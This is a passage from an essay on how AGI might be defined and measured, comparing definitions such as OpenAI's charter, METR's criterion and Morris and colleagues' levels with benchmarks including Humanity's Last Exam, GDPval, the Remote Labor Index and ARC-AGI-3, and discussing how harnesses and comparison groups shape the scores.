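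OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform humans, so a machine exactly as good as professionals in every field would not qualify. Under its definition, the market also determines which work matters. Morris and colleagues object that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined economic value. However, the prices of books or the pay of good managers might partly reflect these abilities.

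Prices also change. If machines make translation almost free, translation becomes a smaller share of economically valuable work, and the work machines still can't do becomes a larger share. A system could therefore keep taking over work but make less progress than expected towards doing "most" economically valuable work. Anyone using this criterion should measure value at the prices of one fixed year.

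The charter doesn't exclude physical work either, though Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not mean to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. OpenAI has not always kept to the charter's wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* used the looser phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Sam Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the company's mission to make sure AGI benefits everyone, but does not define AGI.

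METR's criterion requires expert performance, but it does not require a machine to beat the experts, and it excludes physical work. Its main addition is the length of the projects. A system with no memory between sessions might pass short exams in a hundred fields, but it would have much more trouble running a four-month audit, in which a remark from the first week can explain a discrepancy in the twelfth. The criterion therefore tests memory and coordination, two of the main concerns of people who favour ability lists, without naming either.

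Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sets a higher standard in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. A short notice of the essay, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, lists five properties and suggests using them as a checklist. Of these, only superior intelligence across fields concerns breadth of expertise. Using digital tools and working alone for long periods are the kind of items found on ability lists, and the number of copies and their speed depend largely on the available computers.

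These extra properties suit Amodei's purpose, which is to describe the level of AI that raises concerns for civilisation. According to Fortune (2026), he predicts that by about 2027 developers will have enough computing power to run millions of copies of such an AI at superhuman speed, and asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Such a country could do far more good or harm than one laureate.

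### Generality in degrees

Several of these definitions fit on the grid of performance and generality that Morris and colleagues designed. They place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's version at level 1, "Emerging AGI", and the charter's at level 4, "Virtuoso AGI". They think level 2, "Competent AGI", best fits most older definitions, including Shane Legg's.

A system's level can also depend on who is using it. Morris and colleagues thought the image generator DALL-E 2 was at the expert level because it drew better pictures than most people can, but that it might be only competent in practice because most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. This makes it harder to follow their own advice to judge a system's potential rather than its use, since some of the expertise comes from the user if only a specialist can get expert work out of the system.

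The grid has five levels of performance above "No AI", but only two columns for generality, "Narrow" and "General". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call it a valuable starting point but argue that generality comes in degrees. Regulators and forecasters need to know how general a system is, because a broader system could affect more industries and replace more kinds of worker. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five grades of generality, with a zero grade for systems that can't do any task.

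| Grade | Range of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | one task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| G.2 | a closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | several domains that use different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | the majority of human cognitive domains | none given |
| G.5 | every human cognitive task in every domain | none given |

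Separating AlphaGo from a self-driving car is an improvement, because the car has to combine navigation, obstacle avoidance and traffic rules. The upper grades are less useful. G.3 ranges from a handful of domains to almost half of them, so ChatGPT-3.5 and the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet get the same grade. No person can do every human cognitive task, so nobody would reach G.5.

The grades also don't specify how well a system must perform, only that it must operate "successfully". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy, goal complexity and a system's power to affect its surroundings on separate scales, but unlike Morris and colleagues' percentiles, none of these scales compares the quality of a system's work with that of people. Testers could combine the two proposals by publishing the share of tasks on which a system reaches each performance level. A report that a system is competent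 at 80 per cent of tasks, expert at 40 per cent and superhuman at 5 per cent would be more informative than the word "general" or a single grade.

### Whom to compare the machine with

Every version above compares the machine with people, and the choice of people can determine whether the machine qualifies. The table gives invented scores out of 100 for a machine and four people it could be compared with. The last column shows the number of fields in which the machine does at least as well as each person.

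| | Law | Medicine | Physics | Portuguese | Bookkeeping | Machine at least equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 72 | 65 | 80 | 90 | 40 | |
| Median adult | 15 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 25 | 5 of 5 |
| One lawyer | 75 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 4 of 5 |
| Composite of ordinary professionals | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 3 of 5 |
| Best expert in each field | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 0 of 5 |

Depending on the comparison, someone could use the same scores to argue that the machine is far more capable than a person or that it is not yet as good as one. The lawyer also falls short of the stricter standards, since she matches the composite only in law and never matches the best expert.

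Chen and colleagues argue that a standard that excludes essentially every human must be measuring something other than general intelligence. If "what a human can do" refers to the top expert in each field, Marie Curie fails despite her Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, because she was not an expert in number theory. If it refers to a composite person who is competent at everything, Albert Einstein fails because he could not speak Mandarin.

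Morris and colleagues' "Competent" level has this problem to a surprising degree, because its percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill. A system must match the median Portuguese speaker to pass in Portuguese, and the median bookkeeper to pass in bookkeeping. The level therefore describes a composite of many people, since few individuals would be competent at half the tasks unless most were ones that nearly every adult has learned, such as reading a letter.

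Comparing a machine with a single median adult sets too low a standard in specialised fields. Most adults know almost no Portuguese or physics, so a machine can beat them in hundreds of such fields by knowing a little about each. Beating the median adult is much better evidence of competence on tasks that ordinary adults do well, such as noticing that a customer is upset.

The composite standard is fair if a seller says that one machine can do the work of experts in many fields. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues think industry leaders set their standards by profitability, and so demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries that nobody expects of one person. But a company may sell the same model to law firms, hospitals and translation agencies. The hospital will compare it with a doctor and the agency with a translator, whether or not one person could do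 both jobs.

People also have an excuse for gaps in their knowledge that a machine may not have, which is that they have only one working life. Curie could presumably have learned more number theory if she had spent less time on radium. But if developers have already trained a model on the textbooks of every field, time spent on other subjects can't explain its mistakes in physics.

The composite standard dates back to at least 1997, so it isn't a recent invention of companies that want to delay or inflate claims of AGI. Gubrud's definition from that year required machines to meet it, since no single person can do all the industrial and military jobs he had in mind. Legg and Goertzel's later definition is closer to the standard of an ordinary person.

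The standard of one person is better for deciding whether a machine has the kind of intelligence that people have, and the composite standard is better for deciding whether it could replace a workforce. It is a mistake to switch between them, for example by using a comparison with one person to argue that AGI has arrived and then predicting the economic effects of a machine that matches every profession.

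### How much breadth is enough

The definitions require "several" domains, "most" tasks or "the vast majority" of work. Even an exact percentage would be ambiguous without a unit, such as tasks or occupations. In an economy with ten occupations, each made up of ten equally important tasks, one system might do every task in nine occupations and nothing in the tenth. Another might do nine of the ten tasks in every occupation. Both could do 90 of the 100 tasks, but the first could replace the workers in nine occupations and the second couldn't fully replace anyone.

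The second system might still change the economy more. If employers could separate the tasks it can't do from the rest, one person might do those tasks for ten jobs. But if the task it can't do is noticing when the other nine tasks have gone wrong, each job still needs someone who understands all of it.

Chen and colleagues would say we don't need a percentage, because we can compare a system with clear cases such as a calculator and a person. This works well for a system whose abilities all lie between those two. A machine with uneven abilities doesn't lie between them, because it may be far better than most people at proving theorems and worse than a child at following a change of plan. Making it more like a person in one respect can leave it just as unlike a person in another, and we can't learn from the clear cases which respects matter more.

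People's abilities are uneven too, but much of the unevenness is easy to predict. A surgeon may know nothing about contract law, and she will usually say so. An employer can also assume that if she can do a difficult operation, she can read the patient's chart. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's warning about exams implies that this kind of assumption is less safe for a model. If a model's gaps are scattered within each field, its success at hard tasks is weaker evidence that it can do the easy ones, and counting the fields in which it does well will overstate its breadth.

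This also affects how much hallucinations should count. Chen and colleagues argue that hallucination does not rule out general intelligence, because people also have false memories and cognitive biases and are often confidently wrong. The philosopher Elisa Freschi replies at Daily Nous that models can make completely different kinds of mistakes from people. Another commenter says that a philosophy professor could tell you roughly where her knowledge runs out, whereas a language model's errors are completely unpredictable. Those errors are not completely unpredictable, since models do worse on some kinds of question than others. But the commenter is right that a gap does less damage when people know about it, because they can take those questions to someone else.

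Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish the mixture of performance levels a model reaches, so that users know where to expect problems. They add that the order in which a system acquires skills can matter for safety, and that a system with expert knowledge of chemical engineering but poor ethical reasoning could be dangerous. A count of the fields in which a system is competent would rise when it learned chemical engineering, even if its ethical reasoning remained poor.

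## Testing breadth by examination and by paid work

One way to test whether someone is an expert is to set an examination. Another is to assign work and see whether the result is good enough to pay for. Researchers have tried both on AI systems across many fields, and the systems have usually looked more capable in the examinations.

### Examinations

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known broad examination for AI, with 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, contributed the questions, with $500,000 in prizes offered for the best ones. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another is which syllables in a verse of the Psalms are closed, according to recent research on how medieval readers pronounced Hebrew.

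Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, and the organisers rejected any that the models answered correctly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this check. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the contributors improve them, and the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set. Each question has a short answer that is easy to check but hard to find on the internet.

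This filter partly explains the low early scores. GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent and OpenAI's o1 scored 8 per cent, while o3-mini scored 13.4 per cent on the questions without images. A pupil would do badly on an exam made up of questions she had already got wrong, however much else she knew. The early scores therefore don't measure what share of expert knowledge the models had, and improvements since then are more informative.

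*Watson & Holmes*, a paper from February 2026, gave the top score on the public leaderboard as about 38 per cent. In September, AGI Society listed 57.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra with tools. Phan and colleagues had thought models could plausibly pass 50 per cent by the end of 2025, so progress seems to have been fast but slightly slower than that. The tools may account for some of the latest gain.

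Progress in mathematics was faster. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems run by Epoch AI. The best score on it was about 5 per cent at its launch in July 2025, according to the technology news outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds up to 98. Epoch AI had since corrected the problems, so the two scores come from slightly different tests, but a change this large can't be mostly due to the corrections. Like an olympiad medal, though, the score is evidence of depth in one field rather than breadth.

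Humanity's Last Exam covers many more fields and sets a very high standard in each. No one person could answer most of the questions, so a perfect score would require a machine to match the combined expertise of hundreds of specialists. Even so, Phan and colleagues say that high accuracy would not by itself suggest AGI, because the exam tests structured academic problems rather than open-ended research.

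### What an examination leaves out

An exam question might give an accountant a column of figures and ask for the total. In paid work, a shopkeeper might tell him that her till keeps coming up short and ask him to check the staff's arithmetic. He first has to decide whether arithmetic is the problem, since someone may be stealing or a supplier may be charging twice. He then has to gather the records, including some that the shopkeeper has forgotten about, and a new invoice may force him to redo earlier work. The shopkeeper can hold him responsible if the result is wrong.

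A model can't ask for clarification in *Humanity's Last Exam*, and it doesn't need to, because the questions are unambiguous. In paid work, a client may misdiagnose the problem, and an expert who accepts the diagnosis may solve the wrong one. *XYEval* (2026) comes closer to testing this by adding a misleading suggestion to a request. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 90 per cent of the original tasks but only 75.5 per cent of those with bad advice. GPT-5.5 fell from 80.5 to 64 per cent. Most scores fell, though Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly better with the bad advice on a harder set of coding tasks.

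Phan and colleagues did collect some evidence about whether a model can tell how reliable its answers are. They asked each model how confident it was and compared this with how often it was right. If a model is 90 per cent sure of its answers and gets 10 per cent of them right, the gap is 80 points. The average gap, calculated with extra weight on large gaps, was more than 70 points for every model in the original study. Those models are now old, but newer ones could be tested in the same way.

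### From jobs to samples of work

In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures the share of human jobs a machine could do. It fits the criterion of broad expert competence well because counting jobs measures breadth directly, and a job includes more than its central skill. An accountant's job, for example, includes the work before and after the arithmetic.

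Nobody can test a machine by putting it in thousands of jobs for a year, so researchers have used samples of work, which leave out parts of the job.

The OpenAI paper *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP. Within each sector, it selects the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. Workers in the 44 selected occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a quote for a client who wants medical equipment. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

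For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the model's work with the expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the expert's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent by February 2026, winning 60 per cent of the comparisons and tying 14 per cent.

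If two equally good experts tie 14 per cent of the time, each wins 43 per cent of the comparisons, so each does at least as well as the other in 57 per cent of them. The human level on this measure is therefore 57 per cent, not 100, and GPT-5.2 Pro's work compared very well with the experts'. Its score of 74 per cent doesn't mean it could do 74 per cent of their jobs, because the tasks came with all the necessary context, and Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that depends on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on extensive tacit knowledge. They also found that models did worse when given less context.

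*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for clients on Upwork. (Several of these researchers, including Hendrycks, also worked on *Humanity's Last Exam*.) The projects come from fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. They took the freelancers 29 hours on average, although half took less than 12, and cost about $144,000 in total. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if at least two of them think that its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

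In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. It did even worse by value, earning $1,720 of the $144,000, or 1.2 per cent, because its successes were mostly on cheaper projects. In July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 and GPT-5.5 at 6.3. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 per cent for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.)

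Some of this improvement came from the harness. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had only an hour for each project and little of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. But the harness can't explain all of the improvement, since Fable 5 succeeded nearly twice as often as Opus 4.8 in much the same conditions. Fable 5's budget for each project was three times as large, mainly because the model costs more to run.

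*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is designed for wider coverage. Despite its name, it is a test of work, with 1,490 tasks in 55 digital fields. More than 250 experts helped to build it, contributing projects that had taken them days or weeks. By Sun and colleagues' count, *GDPval* covers 16 of these fields and the Remote Labor Index covers 14. Their own benchmark covers all 55 because they drew up the list themselves, but the comparison still shows how much work the other two miss.

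OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, did best on the 152 public tasks, fully completing 24 per cent. It completed 38.1 per cent of the easiest group and none of the 38 hardest tasks, though a few other agents completed one of those. AGI Society quotes OpenAI's reported score of 59.3 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, again without giving the scoring rule. Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged about 42 per cent with partial credit, so Astra's score is an improvement whether or not it includes partial credit.

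| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects | 1,490 tasks in 55 fields |
| Time a professional needs | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average | hours to weeks |
| How testers judge it | experts compare it blind with an expert's work | people decide whether a client would accept it | mostly programs that check the finished files |
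| Best score at first | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) | 2.5% (Manus, 2025) | 24.0% (GPT-5.5, June 2026) |
| Later score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) | 59.3% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026; scoring rule unclear) |

### Long jobs and small errors

The same model can get very different scores on different tests. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts on 71 per cent of the *GDPval* tasks at its highest reasoning setting, but it completed 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects. GPT-5.5 scored 82 per cent on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent does by typing commands, and 24 per cent on Agents' Last Exam.

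One possible reason is the length of the job. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and an agent gets each one right 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of getting the whole job right is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67 per cent. The agent would score about 98 per cent on an exam that marked each step separately, but it would get the whole job wrong about a third of the time.

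The result depends heavily on whether the agent notices its mistakes. The table shows the chance of finishing a job without any uncorrected errors.

| Steps in the job | No errors corrected | Half corrected | Nine tenths corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 20 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 82% |

An agent that checks its work well can therefore do a job five times as long and still be more reliable than one that never checks. The newer Remote Labor Index runs include a second agent for this reason, and the Center for AI Safety says it improves results.

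Real errors are not independent, however. An agent that misunderstands the brief may get all 20 steps of a job wrong. If this happens in 2 per cent of jobs and the agent does the rest perfectly, it gets 98 per cent of the steps right and also completes 98 per cent of the jobs. The simple calculation underestimates how many jobs such an agent completes.

Evidence from the benchmarks also suggests that task length is only part of the explanation. In software work, agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, which is why METR can estimate time horizons. On the freelance projects, the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as tasks got longer. The Center for AI Safety explains that agents can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but can finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of one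 agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a bad approach. Carrying out each step more reliably wouldn't help much with those failures.

### Files, standards and serious mistakes

Another reason for the gap is that paid work often requires complete, usable files in several formats. An exam answer is usually a few words or a number, but an architect's client wants a floor plan, a three-dimensional model and pictures of the finished room, all showing the same room. In the first Remote Labor Index study, 17.6 per cent of the agents' submissions had corrupted files and 35.7 per cent were incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

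Agents often make such mistakes because they don't look at what they have made. GPT-5 left black squares in more than half of the PDF files it produced for *GDPval*. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to convert its files to images and inspect them, the black squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. A person would hardly need this instruction, but the failure was easier to fix than a lack of professional knowledge.

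Agents sometimes fail because of their tools. Brand and Burnham point out that programs such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux desktops testers gave some agents, so those agents had to use weaker alternatives. About a third of the public tasks on Agents' Last Exam call mainly for graphical software, but agents tended to write scripts instead.

Exams and paid work also differ in how they treat partly correct work. A model that gets one of the 2,500 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* wrong keeps its credit for the rest, but a freelancer who delivers a good animation with the wrong voice-over may have to redo it before she gets paid. On the easiest tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, Codex with GPT-5.5 earned 64.7 per cent of the available credit but fully completed only 38.1 per cent of the tasks.

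The result also depends on who applies the standard. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the agents' files and assessed whether a client would accept them. Its verdicts matched people's on earlier models, but it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the three-dimensional model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. The flaw is only visible when the model is opened in software that agents still use poorly. Automated tests of work can therefore make a system look much better than it is.

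These percentages don't measure how bad the failures are. Suppose two bookkeeping agents each match an expert on 95 out of 100 tax returns. On the remaining five, the first agent formats the returns badly, while the second leaves out income, so the clients are fined. Their win rates are the same, but anyone would prefer the first agent. Similarly, if an agent saves a company $50 on each of 100 contracts but one bad clause costs $20,000, the company loses $15,000 overall.

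Agents' Last Exam partly deals with this by making some conditions compulsory. For example, an agent that writes instructions for a cutting machine gets zero if the tool would collide with something, however precise the rest of the cut is. This scoring is closer to how an employer would judge the work, although someone still has to think of the serious errors in advance.

### Whether jobs measure more than ability

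Morris and colleagues' point that law or custom can keep a capable system out of use also counts against Nilsson's test. A machine might write perfect prescriptions but not be allowed to sign them. Customers may prefer a human therapist even if they can't tell one from a machine in a written conversation. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because rules, habits and procedures had to change first. If we counted the jobs that machines actually hold, we might mistake a change in licensing rules for an increase in intelligence.

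The reply is that this criterion was meant to measure usefulness at work. OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work, and a system that scores well on exams but can't produce anything a client will accept isn't doing such work. Some of what looks like custom is also a reasonable response to unreliable work. A hospital that won't let a new surgeon operate alone may be following tradition, but it may also be checking whether her patients recover.

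The reply is convincing about the quality of work but less convincing about permission to do it. Testers can measure quality separately from permission, and the existing tests mostly do. The *GDPval* graders don't know which work came from a machine, and the judges of the freelance projects ask whether a client would accept the result, not whether a machine could legally sell it. A system doesn't need a licence or a good reputation to do well on either test, so low scores are hard to blame on prejudice or regulation.

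This solution removes some of the competence from the test along with the law and custom. An accountant who answers for her work has to explain it to a sceptical client, correct it when new facts emerge and know when to refuse the job. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and other work that requires dealing with a client or a team, and all three tests of paid work end when the agent hands in its files. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to change jobs rather than eliminate them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking. Sun and colleagues are more optimistic, and argue that an agent that passes their test would be ready for sustained professional work.

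A longer trial could help settle this. A firm could give an agent a real client for several months, with a licensed professional legally responsible for the results, and record how often she had to step in and what would have happened if she hadn't. The law would still require her signature, but the record would show how much of the work depended on her judgement.

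## The objection that both criteria measure skill and not learning

A long trial with one client would show whether an agent could do that client's work. It would be much weaker evidence of how the agent would cope if the client opened a shop in a country with a different tax system. People who take the third position on AGI care more about the second situation, because the agent has to learn something its developers did not prepare it for.

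The objection applies equally to ability lists and to broad expert competence. Once a test has a fixed list of ten abilities or 55 fields, a company can collect practice material for each one and train its system on it. The system's score goes up, but this may reflect the company's preparation more than the system's ability to handle tasks outside the list.

A supporter of broad expert competence could answer that a system trained for every existing job would be general enough for any practical purpose. This is a fair answer as long as the jobs stay the same, but when they change, somebody has to notice, gather new material and retrain the system. According to the objection, that person is supplying the intelligence.

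### A score across all possible environments

The most general version of this idea is in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*, *π*), summed over every environment *μ* in the set *E*

- *π* is the agent, meaning the rule by which it chooses each action from everything it has observed so far.
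- *μ* is one environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce.
- *V*(*μ*, *π*) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment. One with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.
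- Υ(*π*), pronounced "upsilon", is the agent's universal intelligence.

Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it has to work this out from its observations and rewards. A chess program gets a lot of reward in one environment and little in nearly all the others, so its total is low.

Nobody can calculate the total exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can find *K* for all of them. Proving that a 50-bit program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates can approach the true value without anyone knowing how close they are. Their prototype tests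 agents on a sample of environments instead. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test is another attempt to make the idea practical.

The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is best. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. Oddly, under these weights an agent that excels in tiny artificial worlds could outrank one that can run a hospital, because a hospital takes a very long program to describe.

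The formula also counts a reward the same however the agent earned it. If designers built the solutions to the thousand simplest environments into an agent, it would collect rewards in those environments from the first move without learning anything.

### Skill in relation to experience

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, tries to exclude that kind of head start. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much it practised and how much the tasks differ from what it practised. He treats skill as only the product of intelligence. Developers can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks by giving it unlimited practice or built-in knowledge, even if it can barely generalise.

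*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes the measure more simply, as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it required. Roughly:

intelligence ≈ skill gained on new tasks / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two programs reach a skill of 80 points at a new card game, and both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge. The first needs 10 units of practice and scores 80/20, or 4. The second needs 990 and scores 80/1,000, or 0.08. A spectator who saw only their final games would think them equally good. (The units here are invented. Chollet's full version measures knowledge and experience by the lengths of programs, so it is also impossible to calculate exactly.)

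Chollet thinks a general AI should be compared with people and start from similar basic knowledge, so he does not try to cover every possible environment. This makes his measure more relevant to AGI, but tests based on it depend on someone's choice of tasks. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but also questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word. For example, a retired judge who learns new things slowly may still give the best legal advice in town.

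Pei Wang, another early AGI researcher, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system has to cope with unforeseen tasks in limited time and with limited computing power. A program that could try every possible answer would not need intelligence in this sense. Michael Timothy Bennett also defines intelligence as adaptation and describes AGI as an "artificial scientist" that decides which experiments are worth doing, carries them out and learns about cause and effect. Ordinary people do this in a simple form, as when a child flips switches to find out which one works the lamp. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents did badly by this standard because they gave up on their best ideas too soon.

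### ARC-AGI-3

In 2019 Chollet also published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. Language models did badly on the puzzles for five years, even as their scores on other tests rose, until companies trained models to reason at length before answering.

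ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that companies have since trained their models on puzzles like these, whether they meant to or not. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. Such training turned the test, which was designed to resist preparation, into another fixed set of tasks. As evidence of the training, the paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' number code for colours, such as 3 for green, although nobody had mentioned the code or the name of the test.

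ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games instead. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physical forces and other creatures' goals. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and the 110 private ones use mostly different mechanics.

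An agent's score for each level it completes is

(*h*/*a*)²

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the agent took. If people need 10 actions and the agent takes 20, it scores 25 per cent, and if it takes 100, it scores 1 per cent. ARC Prize limits the credit for beating people and gives later levels more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15.

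The official claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level, which was the requirement for a game to qualify. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

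| Model | Date | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | March 2026 | minimal | 0.10% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | minimal | 0.20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | minimal | 0.40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | minimal | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | minimal | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | minimal ("Standard") | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

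An agent that completed only the first of five levels in every game, as efficiently as people do, would score 6.7 per cent. The models tested in March could hardly finish the tutorials. Six months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra with the Provider Adapter beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could finish the games, because it thought AI would need to explore more. But once a leading model has learned a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

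This efficiency is only in actions, because the score doesn't count the computation used to choose them. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. The score also leaves out most of the experience in Chollet's formula, because it counts actions in the new game but not what the model learned in training. Outsiders can't easily check how many similar games a company used in that training.

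### What the harness adds

Astra's two harnesses differ mainly in how much the model can remember. The Standard harness keeps none of the model's earlier thinking except what it chooses to write in its notes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories into summaries.

In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score depended heavily on how much of its earlier work the harness kept. At the time, ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is room for at most about 42 full screens of 4,096 cells each. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced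 a sixth as much text.

The harness affected Astra's score even more. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also corrects its earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, because the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7.

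ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. But the human testers didn't forget their reasoning after every move, so the Provider Adapter is closer to how people played. Remembering what you have just worked out is also part of learning, so a test that prevents it will underestimate how well a system learns.

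When a harness contains strategies for particular games, its designers have done some of the learning. With such a harness, built at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves. This is a good reason to distrust any score on the public games alone, including the perfect score in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which the system's developers reported themselves.

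Some of the early gap between people and machines may have come from the visual format. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public games in short strings of text, and people no longer had their usual advantage in efficiency. But the text versions could not reproduce every spatial puzzle, and the Duke result suggests that Opus 4.6 could see at least one game well enough to win it.

### The reply to Chen and colleagues

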